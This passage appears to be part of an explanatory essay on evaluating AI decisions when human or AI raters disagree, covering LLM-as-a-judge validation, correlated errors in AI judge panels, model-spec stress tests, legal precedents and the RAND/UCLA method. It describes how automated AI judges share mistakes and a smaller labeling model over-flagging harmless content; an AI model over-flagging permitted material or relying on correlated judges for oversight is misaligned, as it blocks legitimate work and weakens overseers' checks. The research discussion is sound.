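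Developers often use one AI model to grade the answers of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. They choose this automated judge by comparing each candidate's ratings with people's. If A and B in the example were candidate judges instead of medical systems, a developer who compared them with the majority labels would choose B.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating indeterminate if a rater could reasonably choose more than one option. Most rating forms use forced choice, which allows only one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which includes every option the rater considers reasonable. The paper first circulated as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

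When reviewers must each pick one label, the same split can come from very different opinions. Suppose six of ten people call an AI answer toxic and four call it not toxic. Perhaps six think only "toxic" is reasonable and four think only "not toxic" is. Or perhaps all ten find both labels reasonable, and six happened to pick "toxic".

The researchers' model describes how opinions turn into votes. Each rater has a stable response set, the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Lapses of attention may change which options they endorse on a particular day. The form then makes them pick one. In symbols,

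$$O = F(E\,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the distribution of stable response sets among raters, $E$ describes their errors, $F$ describes how they pick one option from a set, and $O$ is the distribution of votes. Unless the evaluator knows $F$, infinitely many opinions are compatible with the same votes, even if nobody makes a mistake.

For a question with two options, $F$ can be replaced by one number, $\beta$, the chance that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If 20 per cent of people call an answer toxic and $\beta$ is 0.3, the share who find "toxic" reasonable is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 44 per cent. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the share is 52 per cent, which crosses a cut-off of half.

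The published study covers nine commercial AI models and 11 rating tasks, which include judging whether texts are relevant, fluent, coherent, factually consistent or toxic. The researchers ran each judge ten times per item, with both kinds of form. The judges handled indeterminate items very differently. For the fluency of summaries, estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

They then imagined a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with people's forced choices. The developer uses it either to filter answers, deciding which to block, or to estimate how common a property is, such as the share of a system's answers that are toxic. They compared the chosen judge with the one that did the job best. Standard methods picked judges that performed up to 31 per cent worse than those picked by comparing response sets.

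The rankings sometimes reversed. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In the earlier version, five judges rated online comments for toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always matched people's majority label most often. But if people's $\beta$ was 0.3, Mistral Small was the better filter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people 34.5 per cent less often.

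These figures depend on assumed values of $\beta$ for people. The researchers had only forced choices from people, not response sets, so they tried values within the range they had measured for the judges. If people rarely find both options reasonable, the losses are smaller. One forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of votes with the judge's, did almost as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Developers have also since replaced the models used as judges, and newer ones may handle ties more alike.

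Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. If that isn't possible, evaluators should collect response sets. If forced-choice ratings already exist, 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough in their experiments to recover most of the benefit. If there is no budget for response sets, evaluators should compare vote distributions instead of majority labels.

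Response sets don't identify careless reviewers, because the model assumes that everyone has the same error rates and picks between reasonable options in the same way. A physician who ticks both boxes to avoid thinking would seem to have judged both options reasonable. Planted clear cases would catch this, because ticking both boxes on a clear case is a mistake.

### Why agreement among AI judges proves little

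Developers who can't afford several physicians per case may use a panel of AI judges, and treat a case as clear if they all agree. This works only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges based on five openly available models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided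 only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. These three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't make their errors independent. The correlation among leading models also barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard the items were for weaker models. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still right more often than a vote of the mixed panel (93.3 against 91.5 per cent). The effective number is a guide to how much to trust the judges' agreement, not to how accurate they are.

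In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and their answer differed from the human majority on 9.1 per cent of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

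Some of those "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. At least 80 per cent of the human labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, which means many of the others were contested. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on those 179, and about 2 on another test whose questions had fixed answers. So the judges do share real mistakes, and they probably share preferences on contested items too.

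Statistical corrections helped little. The Dawid and Skene method, which assumes that errors are independent, scored 70.7 per cent on the sentence pairs, slightly below the 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote. Kohli estimates that human panels have about twice as many independent votes as AI panels. This comparison favours people because their votes come from the same pool of labels that defined the right answers.

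An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a case as clear just because AI judges agree on it. If five physicians split on a discharge and nine models all approve it, the models may share a preference. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. For reviewing decision quality, that set should contain both clear cases and cases on which careful physicians stayed split.

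*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed for running many models on the same software tasks. It treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is correct, and disagreement as a strong reason to look more closely. The researchers first discovered that they had accepted a faulty translation when a second model, which they were trying as a way to save money, produced a different one.

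### Finding gaps in written rules

Some disagreements between AI models point to a problem in the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models and scored how strongly each response favoured either value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

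Three AI evaluators then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The table compares random requests with those on which the five models disagreed most.

| Result for the five responses | Random requests | High-disagreement requests |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some don't | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

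If five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may conflict. Such cases were 4.6 times as common among the high-disagreement requests. If five different responses all comply, the rules leave the choice open, and the case is underdetermined. But in most of the high-disagreement requests, the evaluators judged that some responses complied and others didn't, so on their reading the rules ruled out some of the responses. Disagreement between models is therefore a reason to check the rules, but it doesn't prove there is a gap in them.

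The check is rather unreliable. The three evaluators had a kappa of only 0.42, partly because they interpreted the same principles differently. They may also share errors, as other AI judges do, so the percentages are rough.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to separating ambiguous cases from unreliable raters. The researchers had AI models label real conversations for harmful content, using one detailed set of written rules. Three leading models still disagreed in 191 instances. The researchers checked a random sample of these by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model had relied on a specific rule, but not the same one. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the rules left open. Common examples were role-play involving real people and slurs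 in educational material.

A smaller model disagreed with a leading one because it reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed them, for instance by treating fictional characters as real targets. In 93 per cent of these disagreements, the smaller model flagged the conversation and the leading one did not. The smaller model's labels contradicted the rules, so they were rater errors.

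Asking each side which provision it relied on is a useful test for human reviewers too. If one side has overlooked an exception, the evaluator can correct that side. If both sides cite provisions that apply, the evaluator should send the case, both verdicts, and the cited provisions to whoever wrote the rules. That person can rank the provisions, add an example, or state that both verdicts are acceptable.

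### The case for forcing a verdict

All this record-keeping may seem like a way to avoid deciding. A patient must either go home or stay in hospital, a judge must rule even when the case is difficult, and a hospital must either buy system A or not. An evaluator who reports a third of an AI system's decisions as "ambiguous" leaves the difficult judgments to someone who knows less about those decisions.

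Forcing a verdict also keeps bad decisions from being excused as ambiguous. Developers want their systems to do well and physicians may want to protect colleagues, so both have reasons to call a failure a matter of opinion. Honest mistakes can also make a bad decision look ambiguous. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly excusing a clearly poor decision. A panel of five will then split on 41 per cent of such decisions, and a rule that accepts either verdict after any split would count all of those as acceptable.

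Fairness is another reason. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that people in the same situation deserve the same treatment, and that a system in which the outcome depends on who is on duty is a lottery. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same client to differ by about 10 per cent, when the median difference was 55 per cent.

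They also argue that noise makes judgments less accurate, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. If one client pays too much and another too little, the company has made two mistakes. Their formula for overall error is

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose physicians' estimates of the chance that a discharge was a poor decision are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Removing all of the bias would reduce it to 400, while averaging four independent estimates would halve the standard deviation and reduce it to 200.

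The formula requires a true value, which an underdetermined case lacks. The fairness argument doesn't need one, and is the best reason to force a verdict in such a case. But it doesn't support a majority vote by whichever physicians are on the panel. Suppose 60 per cent of a hospital's physicians would always condemn a certain kind of discharge and the other 40 per cent would always accept it. If a single physician judges each case, two identical cases will get opposite verdicts 48 per cent of the time. With panels of five, this falls only to 43 per cent. A ruling that applies to everyone would reduce it to nearly zero, whichever side it favoured.

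People who have to act can follow a fixed rule for split cases, while the evaluator records that the case was split. Courts do something similar when they publish a binding judgment together with the dissents. The rule should be set before anyone sees the results, so that a developer can't choose one that suits its system. It should also require more than one dissent before a case counts as split, so that stray votes don't excuse failures. In the example of five reviewers, requiring at least two dissents would wrongly excuse a clearly poor decision only 8 per cent of the time.

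### Two institutions that live with disagreement

English courts have long had to judge doctors whose peers disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the doctor had given without muscle relaxants. Doctors disagreed about whether to use them. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

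On its own, this would let a profession excuse almost anything that enough of its members did. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), which concerned a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, the House of Lords also required the court to be satisfied that the expert opinion has a logical basis, and in particular that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and did not reject it in that case.

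These cases show how an evaluator can accept two verdicts without accepting every verdict. An evaluator following *Bolam* would ask whether competent reviewers hold the minority view, and one following *Bolitho* would also ask whether their reasons survive scrutiny. The court can still decide a case when responsible opinion is divided, because the law's default is that the claimant loses.

That default suits a trial, where a doctor's reputation is at stake and the claimant has to prove the case, but it may not suit testing an AI system before use. A hospital choosing between two systems wants the better one, and both may be good enough to escape a finding of negligence. If a mistake could kill, the hospital may sensibly treat a split among reviewers as a failure until someone settles the question.

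In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the standard of professional opinion doesn't determine which risks doctors must disclose to patients, because patients are entitled to decide for themselves which risks to run. The conflict between the pneumonia patient's safety and his wish to go home is partly about which risks he should run, so physicians shouldn't be the only people who write the rule that resolves it.

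The RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed another approach in the 1980s to decide when a medical procedure is appropriate. A panel of experts, typically nine, rates each use of the procedure from 1 to 9, discusses the ratings, and then rates again individually, without having to reach a consensus. A median of 7 to 9 means "appropriate", 1 to 3 means "inappropriate", and 4 to 6 means "uncertain". But if at least three of the nine rate a use 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9, the panel disagrees, and the result is "uncertain" whatever the median.

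For example, ratings of 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 have a median of 7 and would count as "appropriate" without the rule on disagreement. Requiring three dissenters also limits the effect of mistakes. If each expert had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rating a clearly appropriate use in the bottom third of the scale, at least one would do so 61 per cent of the time, but three or more would only 5 per cent of the time.

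The method's weakness is that it labels both close calls and sharp disagreements "uncertain". Nine ratings of 5 get the same label as three ratings of 2 and six of 8. Evaluators who use the rule for AI decisions should keep the ratings with the label, so that whoever wrote the criteria receives only the cases that a new criterion could settle.
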